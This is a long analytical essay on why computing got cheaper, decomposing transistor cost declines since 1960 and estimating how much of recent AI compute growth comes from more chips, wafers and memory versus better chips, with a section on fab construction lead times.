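Cannell's argument starts from the historical claim that computing became cheaper because transistors shrank, not because the industry put more of the Earth's resources into fabs. Chip companies and economists have published enough cost figures to test this roughly, back to about 1960. The test has to separate the effect of smaller transistors from everything else that made chips cheaper, including tighter layouts, larger wafers and fewer defects.

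### Moore's two papers

Moore's law originally had little to do with smaller transistors. It grew out of *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), in which Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, mainly asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each. Packaging a chip then cost far more than the silicon inside it, so putting twice as many components in one package nearly halved the cost of each. But a larger circuit was more likely to contain a defect, and beyond a certain size the losses from rejected chips outweighed the saving on packaging.

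In 1965, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. Moore expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. This did not require smaller features. At the dimensions manufacturers already used, 250,000 components would fit on a square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. Yields had to improve, but Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100%.

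Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had raised density by a factor of about 32. Together, these changes explain a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "device and circuit cleverness". Designers had found ways to isolate and connect components while wasting less space between them.

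For the first sixteen years, smaller features contributed less than better layouts to the growth in components per chip. On a logarithmic scale, which lets multiplied factors be added, better layouts supplied about 42% of the growth, smaller features 31% and larger chips 27%. Moore thought better layouts could add at most another factor of four, because the densest chip in the data was a type of memory whose components already sat side by side. He therefore predicted that the number of components would soon double every two years instead of every year.

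Moore (1995) reports in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that growth in the number of components per chip since 1975 had closely followed the product of larger chips and finer lines, leaving almost no growth to attribute to cleverer design. Line widths had shrunk along the same exponential trend for 35 years.

Putting more transistors on a chip does not always make each one cheaper. Doubling a chip's area doubles the number of transistors but also uses twice as much silicon, so it lowered the cost per transistor only while packaging was the main expense. According to *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004), a study by an economist at the University of Texas, packaging was no longer the main expense by 1975. After that, transistors could get cheaper only if more of them fitted on each square centimetre or if the silicon cost less to process.

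### Smaller transistors were also faster

Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor made it faster as well as cheaper. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published the scaling rules in 1974. A designer reduces the transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, which keeps the electric field inside it constant.

*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law* (Jones, 2015) works through the step from 250 to 180 nm, a reduction by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, and each uses half as much power, so the chip gets no hotter. Each transistor also switches about 1.4 times as fast. The same piece of silicon can therefore do about 2.7 times as much work (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4).

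Cannell's claim was about FLOP per dollar, and in Jones's example a third of the gain (again on a logarithmic scale) comes from speed, which transistors per dollar doesn't measure. Cost per transistor therefore understates how much shrinkage improved computing in those decades.

The rules also required a thinner layer of insulation under the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off. At the 90 nm node, this layer became so thin that too much current leaked through it. Power per transistor stopped falling as fast as area, and denser chips began to overheat. Clock speeds stalled around 2003 and 2004 (Flamm 2021, *Measuring Moore's Law*). Intel's desktop processors improved by 58% a year on standard tests of whole-number arithmetic in the late 1990s, but by about 17% a year between 2005 and 2016.

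Manufacturers kept adding transistors, but used them to put several processor cores on a chip. Extra cores help only if software can divide its work among them. Most AI calculations are easy to divide, so GPUs suffered less from the end of Dennard scaling than desktop processors did.

### Splitting up the fall in cost

Flamm writes the cost of a transistor as a product of two terms:

*cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor*

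Smaller features and better layouts reduce the area per transistor. Larger wafers and higher yields reduce the cost of each square centimetre of good silicon, while extra manufacturing steps and more expensive machines raise that cost.

The best long series is for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. DRAM prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 30% a year from 1974 to 1995. During that time, a new node arrived roughly every three years and halved the area of each component, while the cost of good silicon per square centimetre stayed about the same. Flamm calculates that shrinkage alone would have cut prices by 21% a year. Design improvements, such as three-dimensional memory cells, explain the rest. They made each new chip about 30% smaller than finer lines alone would have.

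Over seven nodes, finer features reduce cost by a factor of 128 and ingenuity by a factor of 12, for a combined factor of about 1,550. Finer features therefore account for about two thirds of the fall on a logarithmic scale. The close match with actual prices is weaker evidence than it looks, because Flamm estimated the ingenuity factor from DRAM chips. The decline also slowed from 40% a year up to 1985 to 20% a year in the following decade, which the average does not show. Flamm suspects that Japanese manufacturers had found cheaper ways to process wafers in the earlier years, which would be a real saving unrelated to shrinkage.

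A much rougher estimate covers a longer period, from the first planar transistor, which Moore had designed at Fairchild, to a memory chip of 1995. The chip had over four million transistors and cost less than that single transistor had in 1960. Moore estimated that the cost per transistor had fallen about ten million-fold, while finer lines had raised density by "several thousand". If finer lines contributed a factor of 3,000 and cleverness a factor of 100, a factor of about 30 remains for packaging, yield and everything else. Finer lines then account for three and a half of the seven orders of magnitude. None of these factors is precise, because the estimate uses selling prices and compares a transistor in its own package with a tiny part of a memory chip.

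Intel's published figures cover a more recent period, 2002 to 2014, when its cost per transistor fell about ninefold even though the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon rose two and a half times. Transistor density must therefore have risen about 23-fold, which more than accounts for the fall in cost. Flamm had to read these numbers off a graph and has doubts about them. Transistor area supposedly fell by exactly 38% at each of five successive nodes, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements.

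| Period and product | Total fall in cost | Finer features | Better layout | Wafer cost, yield and packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1995, single transistor to memory chip, using Moore | 10,000,000-fold | about 3,000 | about 100 | about 30 |
| 1974–1995, DRAM, using Flamm | 1,550-fold | 128 | 12 | about 1 |
| 2002–2014, Intel processors, using Flamm | 9-fold | about 23, including layout | – | costs rose 2.5-fold |

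The factor for DRAM is 1 because savings from sources such as wafer size and yield happened to offset the added costs of each new node, which needed more steps and more expensive equipment.

Larger wafers were one of the biggest sources of savings, because many machines take about as long to process a large wafer as a small one. For the same chip process, Jones puts the cost at $1,203 for a 200 mm wafer and $1,936 for a 300 mm wafer. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so each square centimetre costs 28% less. Wafers now have 62 times the area of the 1.5-inch wafers used in 1963. If earlier increases in size cut costs at the same rate, larger wafers alone made silicon five or six times cheaper to process.

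The move to 300 mm wafers shows how larger wafers could cancel out the cost of a new node. Between 130 and 90 nm the price of a wafer more than doubled, but so did its area, and EEJournal's *Costs for Sub-20nm Wafers put Another Nail in Moore's Law's Coffin* (2018) notes that the price per unit area barely changed. Intel expected 450 mm wafers to do the same at 22 nm, but it went ahead with 22 nm in 2012 without them, which helps explain why its processing costs rose so much.

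According to Jones, yields were low in the industry's early days but had passed 90% for most mature processes by 2015. If they started at 20%, an illustrative figure, the improvement cut the cost of each working chip by a factor of 4.5. Fabs also raised the average machine's output from 30% of its theoretical capacity in 1995 to 50–70% twenty years later.

Larger wafers, higher yields and busier machines may together have cut costs by a factor of about 50, separately from any savings from shrinking transistors. This stopped the cost of each new node from cancelling its benefits. Most of these savings are hard to repeat. A yield of 90% has almost no room to improve, although yields on the very large dies in AI chips can still rise somewhat.

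### Costs that fall as output grows

The decomposition tells us how transistors became cheaper, but not why manufacturers managed to keep shrinking them. One possible answer is that the industry kept growing. On a learning curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

*cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)*

Irwin and Klenow tested this in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using quarterly company-level data on seven generations of DRAM memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another company making one. But little of this experience carried over from one generation to the next.

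That last finding limits how much fab scale-up could save. According to Flamm, learning in chip fabs works largely through higher yields, so a factory that already has a 70% yield can cut its cost per chip by at most 30% this way, however many more chips it makes. If costs instead kept falling 20% with each doubling of production, making a thousand times as many chips would cut the cost of each to about a ninth. A new generation of chips offers more to learn, and it usually arrives with a new node.

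It is much harder to tell whether output drives progress over several decades. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared ways of forecasting costs in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using historical data on 62 technologies. Learning curves predicted best, but a simple trend in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year did almost as well. The reason is that output tends to grow exponentially too. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate *g*, the learning-curve formula becomes

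*cost = constant × e^(−bgt)*

where *t* is time. This is exactly the formula for a constant annual fall. If output doubles every year and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, then costs fall by 20% a year, and a graph of costs cannot reveal whether experience or the passage of time was responsible.

People mix up the two descriptions. One speaker at a National Academies event listed a 47% annual fall in transistor costs among "learning curves", although a rate per year is a time trend. The figure also looks too high. Over the four decades it supposedly covers, it would cut costs by a factor of a hundred billion. But Moore said in a 2003 keynote that the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to two ten-millionths of a dollar, a factor of five million.

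Smaller features accounted for most of the cost reduction, but output probably mattered too, because chip sales paid for the research behind each new node. Flamm describes a cycle in which the computer industry bought most of the chips, and cheaper computers then helped engineers design better chips. Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm and about $270 million at 16 nm, which makes sense only if a company can sell a great many of them. The number of manufacturers at the leading edge fell from 20 at 130 nm to five at 22 nm, according to the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*.

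Chip manufacturing's share of US economic output also rose, from 0.09% in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997, according to Flamm's figures. This counts against the second half of Cannell's claim, because progress came from smaller transistors but also used more and more people, machines and money.

Research could also speed up the shrinking. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research group of American chip companies, began coordinating the work of manufacturers and their suppliers so that all the parts of a new node would be ready together. New nodes then started arriving every two years instead of every three. Flamm thinks competition from Korea and Taiwan may also have contributed to the faster pace.

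Transistor shrinkage depended on the industry's growth, so it is misleading to treat the two as rival explanations of past cost reductions. An industry that had stayed at its 1965 size could not have paid for the nodes that followed. If transistors reach a physical limit, selling more chips will no longer help make transistors smaller, but the revenue could still pay for research into better packaging or chip design.

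### Did the fall stop at 28 nm?

Around 2012, chip designers including NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom began to complain publicly that new nodes no longer gave them cheaper transistors. NVIDIA and AMD skipped the 20 nm node and moved to a smaller one five years after launching their first 28 nm graphics chips. A marketing director at Samsung's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, said in 2015 that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* dates the end of the decline in cost per transistor to the 28 nm node in 2011, based on data from the consultancy International Business Strategies that show transistors becoming more expensive since.

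A simple technical reason could explain this. Before EUV machines, lithography could not print lines repeating less than about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. Jones explains that manufacturers had to split finer patterns across two, three or four masks and repeat the printing and etching for each. The extra steps made wafers more expensive just as larger wafers had stopped offsetting such costs.

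Intel reported the opposite. Its 2015 figures for investors showed cost per transistor falling by 22% a year between 22 and 14 nm, faster than at any other step since 2002. Intel had an interest in reassuring its shareholders, but some economists also doubted that progress had stalled. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* reports that David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that official statistics had missed much of the fall in processor prices. The statisticians tracked the listed price of each chip over time, so they did not count the improvement when a better chip replaced it. Flamm rebuilt the price index from detailed data and still found a marked slowdown. He thinks estimates that show no slowdown probably left out important characteristics of the chips.

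Memory prices support Flamm. DRAM prices fell by about 45% a year in the late 1970s, but Korean price indexes were roughly flat from 2011 to 2016, according to Flamm's 2017 draft of *Measuring Moore's Law*. Three companies made most of the world's DRAM by then, so weak competition may have kept prices up. Makers of flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, cut costs without further shrinking the cells. They stacked the cells in layers with existing manufacturing technology, because this had become the cheaper way to add storage.

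For processors, CSET's cost model, the source of the earlier 5 nm wafer price, suggests that cost reductions slowed after 28 nm but did not stop. It estimates what TSMC would charge for a large chip with the same number of transistors at each node. The price falls from $453 at 28 nm to $331 at 16 nm and $233 at 7 nm, then rises slightly to $238 at 5 nm. Costs therefore took about seven years to halve, from 2011 to 2018, instead of the earlier three.

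The disagreement depends partly on whether the cost includes designing the chip. Flamm notes that graphs with rising costs probably include design and masks, while manufacturers' own figures do not, and cites estimates of $170 million for designing an advanced chip at 28 nm and $270 million at 16 nm. Combining these estimates with CSET's prices shows that moving from 28 nm to 16 nm can raise the cost of transistors for a company that sells few chips and lower it for one that sells many. For a company that sells 500,000 chips, the cost per chip rises 10%, from $793 to $871. For one that sells 10 million, it falls 24%, from $470 to $358.

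More recent wafer prices suggest that the decline has almost stopped even for large customers. If we multiply the estimates given earlier for each change of node, a 2 nm transistor costs between 30% less and 13% more than a 7 nm one. Those nodes entered production about seven years apart, and at the old rate of halving every three years, the cost would have fallen by 80% in that time. The 2 nm prices are rumours, and all of these figures include TSMC's profit. TSMC has little competition at the leading edge, so its own costs may have fallen further than its prices.

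### Rock's law

Under Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip fab doubles about every four years. In 1968, a typical piece of equipment for Intel's first factory cost about $12,000. By 1995, Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines handled wafers with 16 times the area, but hardly any more wafers per hour. Manufacturers had made up for this with better yields and fuller use of their equipment, but Moore thought they had little room left to improve either.

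Moore argued that chip sales could not keep growing as fast as fab costs for much longer, so costs might slow the industry before physical limits did. To illustrate this, he extrapolated the industry's growth. Semiconductors were about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on the same trend they would reach 1% around 2005, 10% around 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. He did not believe this would happen, and said that a share much above 1% would surprise him.

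Semiconductors were still far below 10% of world output in 2025. Fab costs haven't followed Rock's law very closely either. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2003 article by Ross, who wrote that fabs should by then have cost $10 billion under Rock's law. They cost about $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s, and machines were processing more than twice as many wafers per hour as at the start of the 1990s. Costs later rose again. The essay gives $1.5 billion for a fab in 1998, $5 billion in 2010 and a 2017 estimate of $20 billion for TSMC's next one. That is a doubling about every five years, though the fabs differ in size as well as technology.

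Ross also objected that a fab's price means little without considering its output. A $100 billion fab would be a good investment if it made transistors cheaply enough to undercut a $10 billion one. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) similarly argues that more expensive fabs had lowered the cost per transistor.

Rock's law describes the rising cost of moving to new technology, so it doesn't support Cannell's view that growth through fabs must be slow. A company that builds a second fab for the same node has no reason to expect the price to double. If transistors stopped shrinking, one of the main causes of Rock's law would disappear.

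Moore's comparison with world output is a better argument for slow growth. If an industry started at 1% of world output and transistors didn't get cheaper, making a thousand times as many chips would cost ten times as much as the world economy produced at the start. The industry could grow that far only if the economy also grew enormously, which the chip production loop is supposed to make happen.

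### How much of the premise survives

Cannell is mostly right that, from the mid-1970s until about 2012, transistors became cheaper because they shrank. Smaller features supplied about two thirds of the fall in DRAM costs, and greater density alone would have cut Intel's transistor costs by more than they actually fell. Shrinking also made chips faster until the mid-2000s. By the arithmetic used earlier for Cannell's argument, if the industry lost two thirds of its progress, computing power per dollar would take three times as long to double. The slowdown could be worse, because some of the other savings came from larger wafers and higher yields, which offer little further savings.

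Cannell's contrast between smaller transistors and greater use of resources is less convincing, because a growing industry paid for the shrinking. The claim also describes the last decade poorly. Transistors have become only slightly cheaper, if at all, since the 7 nm node, and cheaper transistors can explain only a small part of the seventeenfold gain in computation per dollar from NVIDIA's P100 to its H100.

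## How much of today's AI compute growth comes from more chips?

AI compute has kept growing quickly without much help from cheaper transistors. Epoch AI's sales data suggest that about half of the current growth comes from making more chips, though the share depends on whether one counts chips, dies or wafers. Cannell expected growth from making more chips to be slow.

### Counting chips, dies and wafers

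Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 at eight-bit arithmetic, so a chip with 2.5 times that speed counts as 2.5 units. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software.

The compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it was growing about sixfold a year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its next-generation Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

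Performance per chip has risen about 1.6 times a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips must account for the rest:

*growth in number of chips = 2.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.6 times a year*

More chips and better chips therefore each supply about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. But this split mixes two measures, because AI chips moved to shorter number formats during the decade that the 1.6 figure covers, while H100-equivalents keep the format fixed at eight bits. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance in a fixed 16-bit format rose by only 36% a year. If that is the right rate, the number of chips grew about 1.8 times a year and supplied two thirds of the growth.

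Google's AI chips, called TPUs, provide a more recent check. Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. Their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful as in the previous quarter, and the increase in the number of chips accounted for 72% of the growth. The average rose because Broadcom was switching to newer models. Production shipments of the TPU 8i began that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. One quarter is weak evidence about the trend, and this pace probably won't last, since Broadcom would have to ship seven times as many chips a year later.

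Epoch AI's unit estimates for the whole market seem to contradict the even split. In the January 2026 version of its data, the major designers sold about 2.25 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million a year later. That is only 1.2 times as many chips, with 2.9 times as much total compute. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it later reduced its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, which makes the growth in units even smaller. Better chips would then explain more than four fifths of the growth in compute.

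This result depends on what counts as one chip. NVIDIA sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but most of them were Blackwells, which contain two large processor dies, while the Hopper generation has one. A Blackwell therefore counts as two chips when measuring factory output. The number of dies rose by a factor of 1.8, from about 1.07 million to 1.92 million, which accounted for 56% of NVIDIA's growth in compute.

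Even counting dies exaggerates how much the technology improved, because in 2024 NVIDIA sold large numbers of the H20, a Hopper chip it had weakened to comply with US export rules. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. A year later, NVIDIA had almost stopped selling them. Excluding the H20, the number of NVIDIA dies grew 2.4 times and their total compute grew 3 times, so additional silicon supplied about 80% of the growth.

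Wafers are the best measure of how much factory output AI uses. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* add up to about 2.5 million wafers at 5 nm and below in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, or 1.5 times as many. The share going to AI chips stayed roughly constant, so the number of wafers used for AI must have grown at about the same rate. New compute installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the 2024 amount, according to Epoch AI. More wafers therefore accounted for a little over 40% of the increase, although an error of a percentage point or two in AI's small share of wafers would change this figure noticeably.

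| What one counts | Growth in quantity | Growth in compute | Share of growth from quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips, yearly trend since 2024 | × 1.6 | × 2.5 | about 50% |
| All AI chips, third quarter of 2024 to 2025 | × 1.2 | × 2.9 | 17% |
| NVIDIA's dies, same period | × 1.8 | × 2.9 | 56% |
| NVIDIA's dies without the H20, same period | × 2.4 | × 3.0 | 80% |
| AI's wafers, 2024 to 2025 | × 1.5 | × 2.7 | 43% |
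| Broadcom's TPUs, second to third quarter of 2026 | × 1.65 | × 2 | 72% |

The low estimate of 17% comes from counting a package with two dies as one chip. The other estimates of the share of growth from more chips are all between about 40% and 80%.

NVIDIA also seems to rely more on additional silicon than it used to. In Epoch AI's units, an H100 equals 3.2 A100s, the previous generation, and both chips have a single die of about the same size. A Blackwell equals about 2.5 H100s but has two dies, so each die is only about 1.26 times as fast as an H100. Rubin may reverse this, because its peak speed is five times higher without extra dies. A new design arrives only about every two years, so the measured split between more chips and better chips depends heavily on which two quarters one compares.

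### Better chips without smaller transistors

Smaller transistors account for only part of the growth that comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell with closely related versions of the same process, 4N and 4NP. Most of the 1.26-fold gain per die could come from the higher transistor density mentioned earlier, which NVIDIA achieved without moving to a new node.

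Chips also became faster by using shorter number formats and tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI separates these gains from growth in the raw number of operations per second, which was around 20% a year. Rahman reports a higher rate, 36% a year at 16 bits, and attributes the improvement to more transistors, other advances in manufacturing and designs specialised for AI.

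These figures give a rough upper limit on how much smaller transistors contribute. If all of the 36% came from them, they would supply about a third of the 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute. Their real share must be lower, because larger dies and better designs also contributed to the 36%. So if transistors stopped shrinking, at least two thirds of the current growth would continue unless something else stopped it.

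Shorter number formats, one of the other sources, are nearly used up. Performance per chip has grown 60% a year overall but 36% at fixed precision, which suggests that formats and tensor cores together supplied about 18% a year. Without their contribution, if the number of chips kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, compute would grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and the number of chips would account for about 60% of that growth.

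FLOP/s also don't capture all of the improvement in chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while eight-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Agents need a lot of memory because the model stores intermediate results for all the text it has read and written so far. Long conversations fill up the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the system has to move some of this data to slower memory, according to SemiAnalysis.

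Each unit of compute therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for agents, but smaller transistors need not account for much of this gain. NVIDIA's B300, the Blackwell Ultra of the earlier comparison, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, while the H200 has 141. Both use the same generation of memory, and NVIDIA doubled the capacity mainly by putting more memory dies in the package. The improvement again comes partly from using more silicon, though this time the extra silicon comes from a memory fab.

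### Growth by taking a larger share

AI companies can also get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, and gives another estimate of about 12% for 2025. The same four companies used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and most of the advanced packaging.

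Epoch AI puts the designers' share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at over 90% for 2025 as a whole, and at roughly 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded that capacity at the end of the year. The higher figure includes the early months, when the designers were using almost all of the capacity. It also allows for the lag of about two months between packaging and sale, so it starts in late 2024 and leaves out some of the capacity added at the end of 2025.

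AI uses about 12% of leading-edge wafers, so taking all of them would give it a one-time increase of about eight times. If chips stopped improving, AI companies would need 2.5 times as many wafers each year to keep new compute growing 2.5 times a year. If the total supply of wafers grew 1.5 times a year, as it did in 2025, AI's share would rise from 12% to 20% after one year, then to 33%, 56% and 93% over the next three. Soon after the fourth year, AI would be using every leading-edge wafer, and growth in new compute would fall to 1.5 times a year. The yearly output of compute would then double about every twenty months instead of every nine.

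An eightfold increase is an upper limit, because some of the other wafers already go into networking chips and ordinary processors, which AI data centres also need. Wafer prices would also rise as AI displaced customers willing to pay more. And eight times as many processor dies would need eight times as much memory and packaging, and there is no comparable reserve of either for AI to draw on.

This reserve has nearly run out for HBM. Micron put total HBM sales at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, a 1.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the four designers' spending on HBM rose about 2.8-fold, from roughly $11 billion to $31 billion, so their share went from a little over 60% to almost 90%. Part of that gain came from Chinese customers' share. Samsung shipped them about seven million stacks in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed off that market. Buying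 the remaining tenth would increase the designers' supply by only about 12%, so nearly all further growth has to come from producing more memory. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

Individual AI companies can also grow by taking a larger share of the available compute from each other. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the total compute sold by the industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The largest training runs can therefore keep growing faster than chip production, but only as long as other companies have chips or data centres left to give up.

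### Memory takes most of the component cost

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Processor dies stayed at 13% to 14%. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and the remaining parts fell from 15% to about 10%.

These shares are estimates. If only the price of memory is uncertain, memory's share clearly rose, from 48–56% at the start to 60–67% at the end. If every price could be wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap. The errors are unlikely to all be in that direction, and an error that affected both dates equally would leave most of the increase intact.

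Memory has not become much cheaper per unit of AI compute. Chip designers' spending on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew about 2.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, almost exactly as much as the amount of new compute. Their spending on all other components grew only about 1.9-fold, so the cost of those components per unit of compute fell by more than a quarter. The comparison is rough because the compute figure covers the whole world, while the spending figures cover four companies.

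Memory makers still shrink DRAM cells, but in small steps, and AI chips get most of their extra memory capacity from additional dies. Shrinking may still be helping despite flat costs, because suppliers who have sold out can keep any savings as profit. But if Cannell is right that growth becomes expensive once a component stops shrinking quickly, AI companies should notice it first in memory. Cutting the cost of HBM by 20% would lower the total component cost by about 13%, nearly five times as much as the same percentage cut for processor dies.

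### Who would be winning the bet

Habryka's proposed bet required FLOP per dollar to grow by more than 26% a year until the spring of 2029. Epoch AI has since used the sales and prices of 24 AI chips to estimate how fast the performance buyers got per dollar grew. It rose about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. The bottom of that range is well above the rate Habryka needed.

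Performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 2.5 over the period, while the terms of the bet required a factor of about 1.9 by then. It now has to rise only 15% a year to reach fourfold by the spring of 2029. NVIDIA's GB300, the version of the B300 sold with NVIDIA's own processor, offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which also works out to growth of about 49% a year.

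Cannell would have looked right for the first year or so, because performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to H100s. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Cannell's remark that there was almost no improvement was slightly too pessimistic, since the H100 offered about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 on Epoch AI's figures for the first quarter of 2023.

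Estimates of compute growth depend heavily on how a FLOP is defined. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise the result. But it uses whichever format gives the highest result, and for the B300 that is a four-bit format in which the chip is unusually fast. At eight bits the B300 is no faster than the B200, though it costs about $43,000 and the B200 about $37,000.

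Counting only eight-bit operations, a dollar spent on a B300 in 2025 bought about 1.8 times as much compute as one spent on an H100 in 2023, when the H100 cost $30,000. That is slightly behind the pace the bet requires, or almost exactly on it after adjusting for inflation. The B200 is ahead of that pace, at a little over 2 times. Habryka is winning comfortably across the whole market, but the bet would be very close if it covered only eight-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's flagship.

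Epoch AI's prices also differ from the ones Cannell asked for, because they cover only the purchase of the chip and leave out the server, the electricity and the effect of shortages on rental rates. Google's and Amazon's chips look especially cheap because Epoch AI values them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is much less than an outside customer would pay. This has only a limited effect on the average, since most of the spending goes to NVIDIA.

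Habryka's lead is less of a problem for Cannell's broader argument than it seems. Between the H100 and the B200, NVIDIA doubled the number of processor dies but raised the price by less than a quarter. It could do this because the parts cost far less than the selling price. Buyers got cheaper compute, although each wafer did not produce much more of it. This can't go on indefinitely, because the cost of memory and silicon will eventually make up most of the price. After that, compute will get cheaper only if fabs and memory makers lower their costs or designers get more compute from each die.

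Spending on these chips has also risen quickly. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63%, while each dollar bought 91% more performance. If price-performance had improved by only 26%, the annual rate in Habryka's bet, the compute bought in 2025 would have cost nearly $300 billion.

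## How fast can fabs and their machines be multiplied?

Once AI companies have taken over most of the wafers that now go into phones and laptops, their wafer supply can grow only as fast as chipmakers add fabs and fill them with machines. As of late 2026, the machines seem to limit growth more than the fabs do. TSMC earns enough to expand faster than it does, while ASML already has orders for almost all the EUV machines it can make in 2027.

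### From an empty site to finished wafers

A leading-edge fab costs $10–25 billion, according to the engineer cited earlier who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States. Most of that pays for the hundreds or thousands of machines inside. Epoch AI estimates that building a new fab takes four to five years, including permits and other preparation.

Permits can take longer than construction. US federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to matter less in the current political climate. A typical US fab took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, and TSMC expected to need about three in Arizona. The concrete alone takes around a month to reach full strength. The cleanroom must then have no more than 10 or 100 dust particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic foot of air.

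The chipmaker also has to order its machines well ahead. According to the engineer, an EUV machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million. ASML assembles one in four to five months, and installation in the fab brings the total to seven to nine months. Buyers typically wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.

Once the machines run, engineers still have to raise the yield. They look for defects, adjust the process and run another batch, which can take months because each wafer goes through thousands of steps. At a new leading-edge node, raising the yield has usually taken one to two years.

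| Stage | Typical time | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | months to several years | financing, design of the fab |
| Building and cleanroom | 2.5 to 3 years | machine orders, training of technicians |
| Delivery of machines | 12 to 18 months | construction |
| Installation | about 3 to 4 months for an EUV machine | installation of other machines |
| Tuning and yield | 1 to 2 years at a new node | construction, if another fab already runs the process |

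The stages after permitting would take roughly five to seven years if done one after another. Chipmakers save more than a year by ordering machines during construction, but they can't install them until the cleanroom is ready, or run trial wafers until the machines are in place. They can save more time by copying a process that already works elsewhere, because much of the tuning carries over. Building more fabs with the same technology, the kind of growth Cannell had in mind, therefore avoids part of the slowest stage.

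Upgrading an existing fab takes only about two years, according to Epoch AI. The building is already there, so most of that time is spent waiting for new machines.

### Why a long lead time slows growth

As in Binder's model of a whole economy, long construction times still allow fast growth if each batch of projects is larger than the last. What the delay changes is how much chipmakers must build in advance. For a yearly growth rate *g* and a lead time of *L* years,

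*capacity under construction ÷ existing capacity = (1 + g)^L − 1*

At 50% annual growth and a lead time of two years, a chipmaker must have 1.25 times its existing capacity under construction. With a lead time of four years, it must have about 4 times. It has to commit to this construction before it knows whether customers will want the chips, and if demand disappoints it will be left with expensive empty factories. At 14% annual growth and the same four-year lead time, it needs only 0.7 times its existing capacity under construction.

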